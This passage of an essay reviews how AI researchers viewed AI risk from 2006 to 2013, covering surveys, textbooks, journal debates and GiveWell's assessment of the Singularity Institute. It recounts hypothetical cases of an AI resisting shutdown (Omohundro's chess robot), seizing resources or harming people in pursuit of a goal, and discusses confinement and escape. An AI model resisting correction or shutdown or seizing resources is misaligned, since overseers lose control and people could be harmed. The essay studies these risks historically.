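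The people who gave the 5% figure had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many answered or how many worked on AI. A donor could easily have mistaken the figure for the opinion of AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they acknowledge that some may have meant zero. Suppose 60 people wrote a number for AI and 40 left the line empty because they thought the idea absurd. With those blanks counted as zeros, the median for all 100 would lie between the tenth- and eleventh-lowest of the 60 written answers, which could be far below 5%.

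In March 2009, a month after the AAAI panel met, Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the AGI community's conference in Washington. Seventeen said they were doing AI research, and six were PhD students. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent put the chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts adds that a conference on AGI probably attracts people who expect it soon.

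Goertzel and colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity was if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% in all three cases. The other answers varied widely, partly because some people feared the machine and others feared whoever controlled it. The question therefore mixes loss of control with misuse, but the answers still show that some of the people keenest on AGI were worried about it. The results appeared in a magazine in February 2010 and then in a journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011), which stresses how strongly the experts disagreed about timing.

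### Informal polls in 2011 and 2012

Sandberg and Bostrom ran another survey at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible consequences, from extremely good to extremely bad. Many put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the split was more within individuals than between optimists and pessimists. Only eight respondents worked in AI or robotics. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the philosophers and other academics, but with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been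 statistically significant.

Alexander Kruel, a Less Wrong contributor, wrote to academics individually. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces the email, in which Kruel asks about "possible risks from artificial intelligence" and explains that the answers are for a community blog. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees but does not report how many people ignored the email. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The 20 people who gave complete numbers had median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070. The middle date, for a 50% chance, is five years earlier than the one that the AGI-09 attendees gave for the Turing test.

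Kruel then asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done" AI, meaning AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe. Pat Hayes, a pioneer of knowledge representation, replied, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Paul Cohen said near zero, Tim Finin 0.001 and Peter Gacs near 1%. Michael Dyer, the exception, was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found extinction implausible.

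The responses to Kruel's questions are the best polling evidence from before 2014 that AI researchers rejected the danger itself, since many of the respondents did not think human-level AI was far away. It is harder to tell whether they were rejecting the careful form of the argument. William Uther, for instance, doubted that "'Terminator' style machines" would run amok, although Kruel's questions did not mention such machines.

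Robin Hanson, an economist who had previously worked in AI, distrusted forecasts of dates, so he asked researchers about past progress, which they might know better. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking people with twenty years' experience what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in that time. At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, the answers were about 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration in progress. Other researchers he had asked by the end of 2013 gave a wider range of answers, from under 1% for computer-assisted training to 20% for natural language processing. In one subfield, constraint satisfaction, machines had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

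If 5–10% of the distance takes twenty years and the pace stays constant, the rest takes between 180 and 380 years. Hanson himself concluded only that it would take at least a century, and maybe many. The calculation depends on the constant pace and also on whom he asked, because a subfield that has taken off recently has few twenty-year veterans. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that when a larger sample answered the same question in 2016, the method gave 142 years for respondents with twenty years in their subfield but only 36 years for all respondents together.

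### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom ran the first survey that allows a comparison between mainstream researchers and AGI enthusiasts. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the same online form to four groups, and 170 of 549 people answered (31%):

- 43 of 88 participants (49%) in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised;
- 72 of 111 participants (65%) in two AGI conferences at Oxford, one of them about AGI's impacts and risks;
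- 26 of about 250 members (10%) of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29%), according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. They later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most".

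Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the whole sample; 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the most-cited authors; and 2022, 2040 and 2065 for the AGI attendees. These dates are surprisingly early, considering how many people at AI@50 had voted for "more than 50 years" or "never".

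One reason is that Müller and Bostrom left out everyone who answered "never" when they calculated the medians. This hardly matters for the 50% date, where only seven people gave that answer, but 28 did for the 90% date. Half of the remaining 142, or about 71 people, named 2075 or earlier, which is only 42% of all 170 respondents. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine, yet only seven answered "never" for the 50% date, so more than 20 of them must have named a year.

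The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI attendees' median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The most-cited authors' median was 50%. For the same outcome within two years, the medians were 15% and 5%.

For the question on danger, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The AGI attendees gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", an average of 24%, compared with 18% from the philosophy conference attendees, 8% from the most-cited authors and 6% from the Greek researchers. The most-cited authors gave another 13% to "on balance bad" and 60% to the two good outcomes.

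Müller and Bostrom's abstract puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The AGI attendees, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, raised that figure considerably. The most-cited authors put the chance at 21%, including 8% for existential catastrophe. Even 8% is too high to count as a dismissal. A donor who accepted it would rank AI among the most serious problems in the world, even after discounting for the possibility that high-level machine intelligence never arrives. However, respondents could count war, tyranny or any other route to catastrophe, so the 8% is not an estimate of loss of control.

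### Questions about timing and questions about danger

In the table, three years in a row are the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

| Poll | Who answered | Timing | Danger | Public by the end of 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists; response rate unknown | 44 of 62: about 50 years or more | Takeover: about half "negligible", most others "substantial" | Yes |
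| AI@50, 2006 | 123 researchers and students | 41% over 50 years, 41% never | None in the published results | Not formally |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 online volunteers | Median between 2030 and 2050 | Not asked | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Attendees of a conference on catastrophes; number unknown | Not asked | Extinction by 2100: median 5% | Yes |
| Goertzel and colleagues, March 2009 | 21 AGI conference attendees; response rate unknown | 2020, 2040, 2075 | 4 of 21 above 60% for a bad outcome | No (2010) |
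| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference attendees (41%) | 2028, 2050, 2150 | Much weight on both extremes | No |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 academics and others; response rate unknown | 2025, 2035, 2070 | Extinction: mostly near zero | No |
| Hanson, from 2012 | A few veterans at a time | Mostly 5–10% of the way in 20 years | Not asked | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013: all | 170 people (31%) | 2022, 2040, 2075 | Existential catastrophe: mean 18% | No |
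| The same: most-cited authors | 29 people (29%) | 2024, 2050, 2070 | Existential catastrophe: mean 8% | No |

The only polling data on how mainstream AI researchers saw the danger of AI comes from the 1972 poll, some of the replies to Kruel's emails, and the Greek and most-cited groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, two groups that sent 55 replies in total. The other figures on danger come from people who attended conferences on catastrophes, AGI or the future of machine intelligence.

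The timing column has more entries, but each row uses a different milestone. A machine could do most jobs as well as a typical worker and still lack the scientific creativity that Sandberg and Bostrom required in 2011. That may help explain why their 90% date is 2150 and Müller and Bostrom's is 2075.

### How far self-selection could move a result

The 100 most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed are the closest thing to a sample of the field's leaders, but 71 of them did not reply. The invitation urged them to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". It also announced that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which undid some of the effort to keep the wording neutral. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take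 part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

Let *x* be the average probability of existential catastrophe that the 71 silent authors would have given. The average for all 100 is then

$$\bar{p} = 0.29 \times 8\% + 0.71\,x$$

If the authors who did not reply held the same views as those who did, the average stays at 8%. If they were as worried as the AGI attendees (24%), it rises to 19%, but this is unlikely, since worried people had more reason to reply. If they would all have said zero, it falls to 2.3%, a little over a quarter of the published value, and correcting for self-selection could not lower it further.

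With 71 zeros among 100 answers, the median is zero. A donor who wants to know what the typical expert believes would therefore use zero as the chance of existential catastrophe, while one who averages the experts' probabilities would use 2.3%. The 8% average among the 29 who replied may also come from only a few people, since two answers of 100%, one of 32% and 26 zeros would give the same figure.

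The dates are more sensitive to nonresponse. About 15 of the 29 respondents gave 2050 or earlier as the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. If the 71 who did not respond had the same outlook as the voters at AI@50, about 13 of them would have expected human-level AI within fifty years. Together, these two groups would make up fewer than a third of the 100, and the median date would move well past 2050.

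Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought by picking 17 from the most-cited group and 11 from the philosophy conference and pressing them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did, which doesn't support the suspicion that non-respondents were sceptical. But two people are too few to represent the group's 71 non-respondents, and people who answer a personal email may differ from those who ignore it. Some people had no view. For example, PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, includes one from a person who filled in the form and reported having "no interest or opinion" on the questions.

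### What a screener could have concluded in 2009

At the end of 2009, a diligent cause screener could have found Michie's article, Klein's web poll and the Oxford survey of catastrophic risks, and might have heard about the votes at AI@50. Those votes were consistent with the panel's impression that human-level AI was distant, but 23 of the 123 voters expected it within fifty years. A screener who treated that share as a rough probability would have put the chance of human-level AI by 2056 at nearly one in five, which is too high to ignore if the danger is real.

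Both available poll results on danger went against the panel's conclusion. Neither deserved much weight, because Michie's respondents had answered 37 years earlier, when AI was a different field, and the Oxford respondents had an obvious interest in catastrophes. But no poll showed a large majority of AI researchers calling the danger negligible. Anyone who said in 2009 that the experts had rejected long-term risk was relying on 25 panel members and the general impression that the field was unconcerned.

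The polls therefore justified saying that most AI researchers thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, and that nobody knew how many of them would consider it dangerous. A charity evaluator could easily have surveyed them in 2009. Müller and Bostrom later surveyed the most-cited authors with only a list of addresses, a web page with seven questions and up to two reminders. With a similar response rate, though, the evaluator would still have had to guess what most of the field thought.

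## What researchers wrote, and why most wrote nothing

A screener could not tell from the polls why AI researchers were unworried, or whether they had thought about the danger at all. To find out, someone had to read what researchers had published, which between 2007 and 2012 amounted to a few pages of a textbook, a magazine's special report, a handful of journal articles and one large symposium. AI researchers wrote 8 of the symposium's 26 papers.

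### The standard textbook

The dominant textbook was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who was then Google's director of research. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reports that 1,200 universities used it and quotes at length from the third edition's section on ethics and risks. Russell and Norvig give one or two paragraphs each to job losses, too much or too little leisure, the loss of people's sense of being unique, misuse, and the loss of accountability. They then spend three and a half pages on whether success in AI might end the human race.

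Russell and Norvig ask whether AI is riskier than ordinary software, and look at three things that could go wrong. A system may misread the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. Its makers may give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people always find some way to suffer. Finally, its learning may lead it to behave in ways nobody intended, which they consider the most serious danger and the only one unique to AI. Here they quote Good on the intelligence explosion and cite Omohundro's chess program. They also cite a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

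They also cite Yudkowsky's chapter and pose a dilemma about values. If engineers in 1800 had built a very powerful agent with the morals of their day fixed in it, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But engineers who let an agent's values develop need some assurance about where those values will end up. The agent might notice that people feel free to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people.

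This passage is the best evidence that the argument had reached mainstream researchers. Two of the most prominent people in the field had presented it to students and named a mechanism, which the chairs of the AAAI panel did not do. But the passage takes up three and a half pages near the end of a book of more than 1,100. Russell and Norvig give no probability or date in the passages MIRI quotes, and they conclude only that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, which a student could accept without changing what they planned to work on.

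A rival 2010 textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth was closer in tone to the panel. Its section *Social and Ethical Consequences* acknowledges that machines that decide for themselves might act in unforeseen ways "beyond our control". But it treats robot rebellion as a fear in the "collective subconscious", alongside Frankenstein's monster, and gives more space to intelligent cars, energy use and care for older people.

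### The magazine's experts

A screener searching for "experts on the singularity" would probably have found the June 2008 special report in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineering society. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, refers to "the creed of the singularitarians" and their hope of escaping death, illness and "poor cellphone reception". Zorpette considered a conscious machine central to every version of the singularity, and much of the report is about consciousness and uploading minds. The argument for loss of control does not depend on consciousness or uploading; Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would resist being switched off whether or not it felt anything.

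The ten "tech luminaries" who added short comments included Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel; the psychologist Steven Pinker; a chip company's chief executive; and several investors. Only two worked on anything close to AI: Douglas Hofstadter, who modelled mental processes on computers, and Jeff Hawkins, whose company was designing a computer memory based on the human neocortex. The one leading AI researcher with a full essay was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who discussed a machine takeover in a few paragraphs. The report was a fair sample of opinion among prominent technologists but not among AI researchers, and it contained almost nothing about the danger.

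### Too distant to plan for

Few AI researchers argued in print that human-level AI was impossible. Russell later wrote, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that he knew of no serious AI researcher who had publicly taken that view before a 2016 report. Researchers usually claimed that it was a long way off. Brooks said it would require a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding, which he thought might take 10 years or 100. Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but thought the consequences would be enormous if it did. Moore was also sceptical, though he admitted that he did not know why.

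Researchers have a good reason to put off safety work if advanced AI is far off and nobody yet knows how it will be designed. Work on the wrong design is wasted, and later researchers will know the right one. Poole and Mackworth came close to this argument when they complained that much discussion of robot ethics presupposes technical abilities that do not exist.

Drew McDermott of Yale made the most scholarly attack on early dates in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), seven pages in the field's leading journal. Ben Goertzel, an organiser of the AGI community, answered in the same journal a year later. According to Proulx's (2007) summary of the exchange, McDermott objected that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer would not explain intelligence, and that machines could not go on improving without limit. Goertzel agreed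 that Kurzweil was too confident. He wanted confidence intervals instead of dates, and a range of scenarios, some of them bad. The two men therefore held similar views on dates, and McDermott's objections did not apply to anyone who declined to give one.

McDermott then criticized Chalmers's 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had invited responses to it. Chalmers answered 26 of the responses in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). McDermott thought people should worry about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they should worry about dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that one topic can matter more than another without making the other unimportant. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. He added that they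 may achieve nothing, but that nobody can judge this without first doing much of the thinking.

That is a sound reply for a large research community, which can easily spare a hundred people. It helps a donor less, because McDermott's objection is about ranking risks, and a donor with a fixed budget has to rank nuclear war against AI.

The estimates of the distance to advanced AI also had less support than the reputations of the people who gave them suggested. Hofstadter, for example, admitted many years later, in remarks quoted in *douglas hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and ai*, that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

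### Diminishing returns

Critics of the intelligence explosion often accepted that machines would improve themselves and denied that the improvement would run away. McDermott pointed out that a series of gains can go on forever and still approach a limit. Suppose the first redesign adds *g* to a machine's intelligence, and each later one adds a fraction *r* of the gain before it. The total is then

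$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots=\frac{g}{1-r}$$

If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds 2*g*. If each is 99% of the one before, the total approaches 100*g*. McDermott was therefore right that a machine could improve forever and still never pass some limit, but his point doesn't establish where that limit lies.

Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition. Each generation in his argument exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount δ, so *n* generations gain at least *n*δ, which eventually passes any level. This makes the argument valid, but leaves open whether such a next generation can always exist. Chalmers had argued that it can, using a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of what it can design. He thought his argument might depend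 largely on this thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences had raised a good objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Call someone who teaches better than any existing teacher a "superteacher". Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. A teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains have limited capacity. Designing machines may be different, because a designer can increase a machine's capacity in a way that a teacher cannot increase a pupil's. But that difference needed to be demonstrated, and nobody had done so by 2012.

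Hawkins compared the idea to a computer that designs faster computers. He thought progress might speed up for a while, but that computers can only get so big and so fast. He added that an intelligent machine would have to train in each domain, which takes time. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a Less Wrong page that paired objections with replies, has answers to both points. Physical limits leave room for a machine clever enough to transform the solar system, and many copies of a machine could learn at once and share the results. These answers show that an explosion is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

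Chalmers also argued that even if no machine could think much better than a clever person, one might think much faster. He imagined a machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project had done in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so even if hundreds of copies shared the work, each would have to run about 158 million times as fast as a person.

For a donor, the most important part of this dispute is how much the sceptics conceded. Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly, and McDermott allowed for such machines too. On either view, the question of control arises even without an intelligence explosion. One commenter on the Less Wrong page similarly complained that the advocates relied too heavily on the explosion. It made the problem more urgent, but people could also lose control of the future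 slowly.

### A bag of tricks

Intelligence may be a collection of many separate skills, each with its own problems. If so, a machine that gets better at one need not get better at the rest, and there is no single quantity that could explode. *The Singularity, Again* reports that the philosopher Ned Block suggested at a discussion of Chalmers's work that human intelligence might be such a "bag of tricks". Hanson compared minds to cities, whose many parts depend on each other in intricate ways. Nobody has a theory that would make a city suddenly better at everything, and Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, as cities do.

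The narrow programs of 2008 fitted this view. Advocates replied that an intelligence explosion does not need one insight that improves every skill. A program able to improve itself in many small ways could make those improvements quickly, one after another, because it could copy itself and think at machine speed. Hanson would answer that this assumes the hard part has been done, which is building a program that is already good at many kinds of improvement.

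Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred to mean much. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about. This seems right, and it also matters for judging the danger, because a machine much better than people at planning, persuasion and writing software could be very hard to control even if it could not write a decent poem or tie a shoelace.

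### Machines have no drives unless someone supplies them

Hawkins was sure that no intelligent machine would "wake up" one day and decide to enslave its creators. The reasoning behind this is sensible. People want power and fear death because they evolved to, and machines did not evolve. A machine will want whatever its designers build into it, and they have no reason to build in ambition.

The reply to Hawkins on the Less Wrong page first agrees with him, then makes Omohundro's point that a machine can do harm without malice. By 2009 that point was in the standard textbook. The mathematician John Casti, another of IEEE Spectrum's commentators, expected people and machines to coexist more or less peacefully "unless human interests start to interfere with those of the machines". He meant this as reassurance, but Omohundro had argued that human interests would interfere with those of the machines.

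Brooks was the sceptic who eventually addressed this version of the argument directly, some years later. Brooks (2017) calls it "just plain dumb" to imagine a program clever enough to outwit human society in pursuit of a goal that people gave it, yet unable to understand that it was causing them problems. The objection has some force against a machine that misreads an instruction, but Omohundro's robot does not misread anything. It may understand that its owner wants it to stop, yet carry on because only games of chess count towards its goal. Brooks's objection applies to this robot only if a machine that understands what people want will also act on it, and he does not argue for that.

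### Engineers will fix faults as they appear

Brooks had been making a more practical case since the start of the decade. He told Salon (2002) that people would notice when they disliked "uppity robots" and would put controls in them. He thought a lone genius secretly building a dangerous robot was about as likely as someone building a 747 in the back yard. In 2008 he added that machines would become intelligent gradually, generation by generation, under ordinary commercial pressures. He expected people to stay a step ahead of them by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

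Most engineering works this way. Nobody gets a complicated system right the first time. Faults show up in early versions, when they are easy to correct, and a committee trying to list them decades ahead would list the wrong ones. In 2017 Brooks observed that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than humans and have desires of their own, without proving any theorems about them.

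The method works only if faults appear while the machine is still weak and people can then correct it. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine shows no fault until it is strong, and Omohundro's chess robot resists correction. Both cases were hypothetical, while Brooks based his argument on a century of engineering. But the comparison with horses is weak, because no horse has been better at planning than its rider. Some hoped that people could keep up with machines by merging with them, but a writer on Less Wrong objected that an engineer cannot install a program's new algorithm in their own neurons.

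Three contributors to the symposium tried to specify the controls. Hanson proposed treating machines as people treat the next generation, with contracts and laws. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wanted to confine an intelligent machine so that it could never escape, and traced the problem to work on computer security in 1973. Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, to stop anyone from building anything more capable until researchers understood the risks. Chalmers objected that people may have nothing to offer a far more powerful machine in exchange for keeping a contract, and that somebody will sooner or later release an unconfined machine. He also argued that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time one exists, an ordinary AI will probably have surpassed it.

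"Engineers will fix it" could still prove true, but only if somebody did the work, and in 2012 hardly anyone was doing it. A donor could have accepted everything Brooks said about gradual progress and still have wondered who would design the controls.

### Dissenters inside the field

Omohundro had been a computer science professor, but by 2007 he was running his own small company. The textbook gave his paper a much larger readership than the AGI conference had. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) chose the paper as one of five famous predictions to analyse, along with the Dartmouth proposal and Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI. They published through the Future of Humanity Institute, where people had been reading Omohundro for years, so their choice shows his standing among people who studied the risk, not in AI at large.

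Shane Legg was younger and less well known. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, and in 2010 he helped found DeepMind, then an obscure London start-up. Answering Kruel's questions in 2011, Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. A screener reading those answers then would have had no particular reason to give them more weight than Pat Hayes's answer of "Zero".

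The symposium suggests that AI researchers had more sympathy for the idea of an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" implied. By Chalmers's count, eight of the contributors were AI researchers. Hutter, Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber thought a singularity likely, and Goertzel, Yampolskiy and Murray Shanahan were at least sympathetic. Only McDermott and Igor Aleksander rejected it outright. But people who agree to write about the singularity in a philosophy journal are not typical AI researchers, and several of these eight belonged to the small community trying to build AGI.

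Researchers who believed in an intelligence explosion did not necessarily fear one. Schmidhuber thought that his own designs, programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that a change would help, were well on the way to setting one off. Of the eight, only Goertzel and Yampolskiy wrote mainly about how to make it go well. Some people in AI did take the danger seriously, but the two with the most standing in 2009, Russell and Norvig, had written only a few textbook pages about it.

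### Russell's explanation of the silence

Thousands of AI researchers published nothing on the subject. Russell tried to explain why in his 2014 interview with GiveWell. In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture", and came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to think about the long-term effects of major advances.

One reason he gave was that the subject seemed unserious, because for years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers could also take a warning as an attack on their field by people who feared technology, and having devoted their careers to AI's benefits, they had little wish to spend energy on it. Time spent on a speculative problem was also time taken from projects that could show results. He added that the field was fragmented, with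 no international body to issue guidelines.

Russell stressed the lack of a technical framework more than any other reason. Even members of the AAAI panel had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before they went further. A researcher who read Omohundro in 2008 and was alarmed would have had no earlier results to build on. They could not have written the kind of paper that earns an AI researcher a job, so their list of publications would have looked the same as an unworried researcher's.

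Russell was not a neutral witness, since he thought his colleagues were mistaken and was advising a Cambridge centre set up to study such risks. People in his position often explain disagreement by other people's motives. But some independent evidence supports his account. IEEE Spectrum's mockery and Horvitz's remark about the Rapture show how unserious the subject seemed, and McDermott's complaint that people should be discussing nuclear war is an argument about where attention should go. The claim about defensiveness has the least support, because an AI researcher who says that a fear is baseless may be protecting the field or may simply believe it, and the statement alone doesn't show which.

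How much a screener should have learned from the silence depends on whether researchers would have spoken up if the risk had been serious. Write *R* for a serious risk and *S* for a field that is mostly silent:

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)+P(S\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

Suppose a screener starts with a 10% chance that the risk is serious, and thinks the field would be 95% likely to stay silent if it were not. If Russell is right, the field would be nearly as likely to stay silent about a serious risk, perhaps 90%, so the silence lowers the screener's estimate only to 9.5%. If researchers would have been likely to raise the alarm, with only a 30% chance of silence about a serious risk, the estimate falls to 3.4%. The figures are invented, but they show that on Russell's account the silence is much weaker evidence against the risk, though still not evidence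 for it.

### Good reasons that nobody published

A more favourable reading is that the researchers kept quiet because they had good reasons for their view and saw no need to publish them. Scientists seldom write papers against ideas they consider baseless, because journal editors do not want them and a refutation does little for a career. Somebody who has spent a year teaching a robot to find a door handle also knows things about how far off human-level AI is that are hard to set out as an argument, and so may be right without being able to convince a philosopher.

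If the researchers who wrote nothing had such reasons, their colleagues who did write should have given some of them. They did so on timing, but offered much less on danger. Brooks's four abilities were a concrete list of unsolved problems, and everyone who worked on vision or language knew how far away a solution looked. Chalmers found that three of the seven symposium contributors who rejected the singularity outright engaged with his arguments in detail, and McDermott was the only AI researcher among those three. Aleksander argued that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete knowledge of how people think. Chalmers pointed out that artificial evolution or machine learning, which was already well known in 2012, might succeed without that knowledge.

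This test is not conclusive, because the people who answered did not necessarily have the best reasons. A roboticist with a decisive objection but no interest in philosophy journals would not appear in the record. Still, the pattern fits a field that had thought a lot about how hard its problems were and very little about what would follow from solving them. Russell made that complaint to the field in 2013, at a panel he organised for its main international conference. His slides, *The Future of AI*, listed researchers' reasons for wanting ever more intelligent systems and for believing they could build them, under the subtitle "What if We Succeed?"

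We probably can't learn now how many of the silent researchers had encountered the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) notes that earlier surveys of AI experts had not measured their familiarity with AI safety. In 2009, a screener could have got some idea by asking a dozen professors to explain, before dismissing the argument, why a chess robot might resist being switched off.

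## How GiveWell read the experts' silence, 2007–2013

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell left the fullest record of anyone who had to decide what AI researchers' silence meant. Between 2010 and 2012 he published a blog post about the Singularity Institute, notes of an interview with its staff, a long exchange with one of its donors and a detailed critique. In 2016 he looked back on the reasoning behind these writings in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

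### From missing endorsements to hidden counterarguments

By his own account, Karnofsky accepted in 2007 that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he had changed his mind, he stood by both statements.

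He held back because he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked at who supported them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and he considered this the most important fact about the institute. His reasoning, as he described it in 2016, went roughly like this:

1. The more important a subject is, the more likely it is that some community has deep expertise in it, with credentials an outsider can recognise.
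2. There should therefore be experts on the dangers the institute describes, and its own staff do not seem to be those experts.
3. The experts do not endorse the institute's arguments.
4. The easiest explanation is that they have strong counterarguments and have not bothered to engage.

A donor who accepts all four steps should keep the money, even without knowing the counterarguments. This is an unusual kind of deference, because Karnofsky inferred the experts' conclusion from their silence.

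The first step holds for a disease that already kills people, because its victims attract doctors, funders and eventually university departments. A disaster that has never happened attracts none of these, however serious it would be.

The third step conflates endorsing the institute with sharing its concern. Russell and Norvig had taken the danger seriously in their textbook, but they had not urged anyone to donate to the institute. A researcher could agree with the institute about the danger but think it was the wrong organisation to address the problem. The lack of endorsements is therefore better evidence about the institute than about the risk.

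The fourth step is the weakest, because experts who have never considered an argument are as silent as experts who have refuted it. Karnofsky found some support for his explanation in the fact that a broad variety of other people thought the institute's views "wacky" or "silly". He assumed that ideas so few people accept usually don't deserve wider acceptance. But many of those people probably knew the idea from the same films and Kurzweil bestseller, so their reactions added less evidence than their number suggests.

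### The interview of February 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. They estimated that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky asked whether he should tell existing donors that the institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

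Karnofsky told the institute that he agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that AI with the wrong goals could end human existence. His intuition was that its work would not help, but he said this intuition did not matter much because he knew so little about AI. He gave more weight to the people who "ought to know better". The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge disagreed with the institute for the same reasons he did.

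The acquaintances' disagreement was evidence, since they had heard the argument and rejected it, though a few people from one man's circle may well think alike. The famous researchers had given no opinion. Karnofsky nearly recognized this difference when he told the institute that he had seen few knockdown answers to its arguments, but that this might be because the people best able to answer were "more or less ignoring you". He was right that the lack of rebuttals did not vindicate the institute. But if those people had ignored its arguments, their lack of endorsement was weak evidence against it too.

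Since Karnofsky could not judge the research, he asked for achievements he could judge, such as patents or commercially successful software. He argued that a team with rare insight into intelligence ought to be able to build a better speech recognition or translation program along the way. The staff were wary because knowledge that helps people build AI in general might bring the danger closer. Karnofsky doubted that a translation program would do much harm.

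His test was appealing to an outsider because customers and patent examiners would do the judging. But it measured skill at building AI, and a person can be good at foreseeing how a machine will fail without being able to build one. A team could also pass the test and still be wrong about the danger.

### Jaan Tallinn asks the developers

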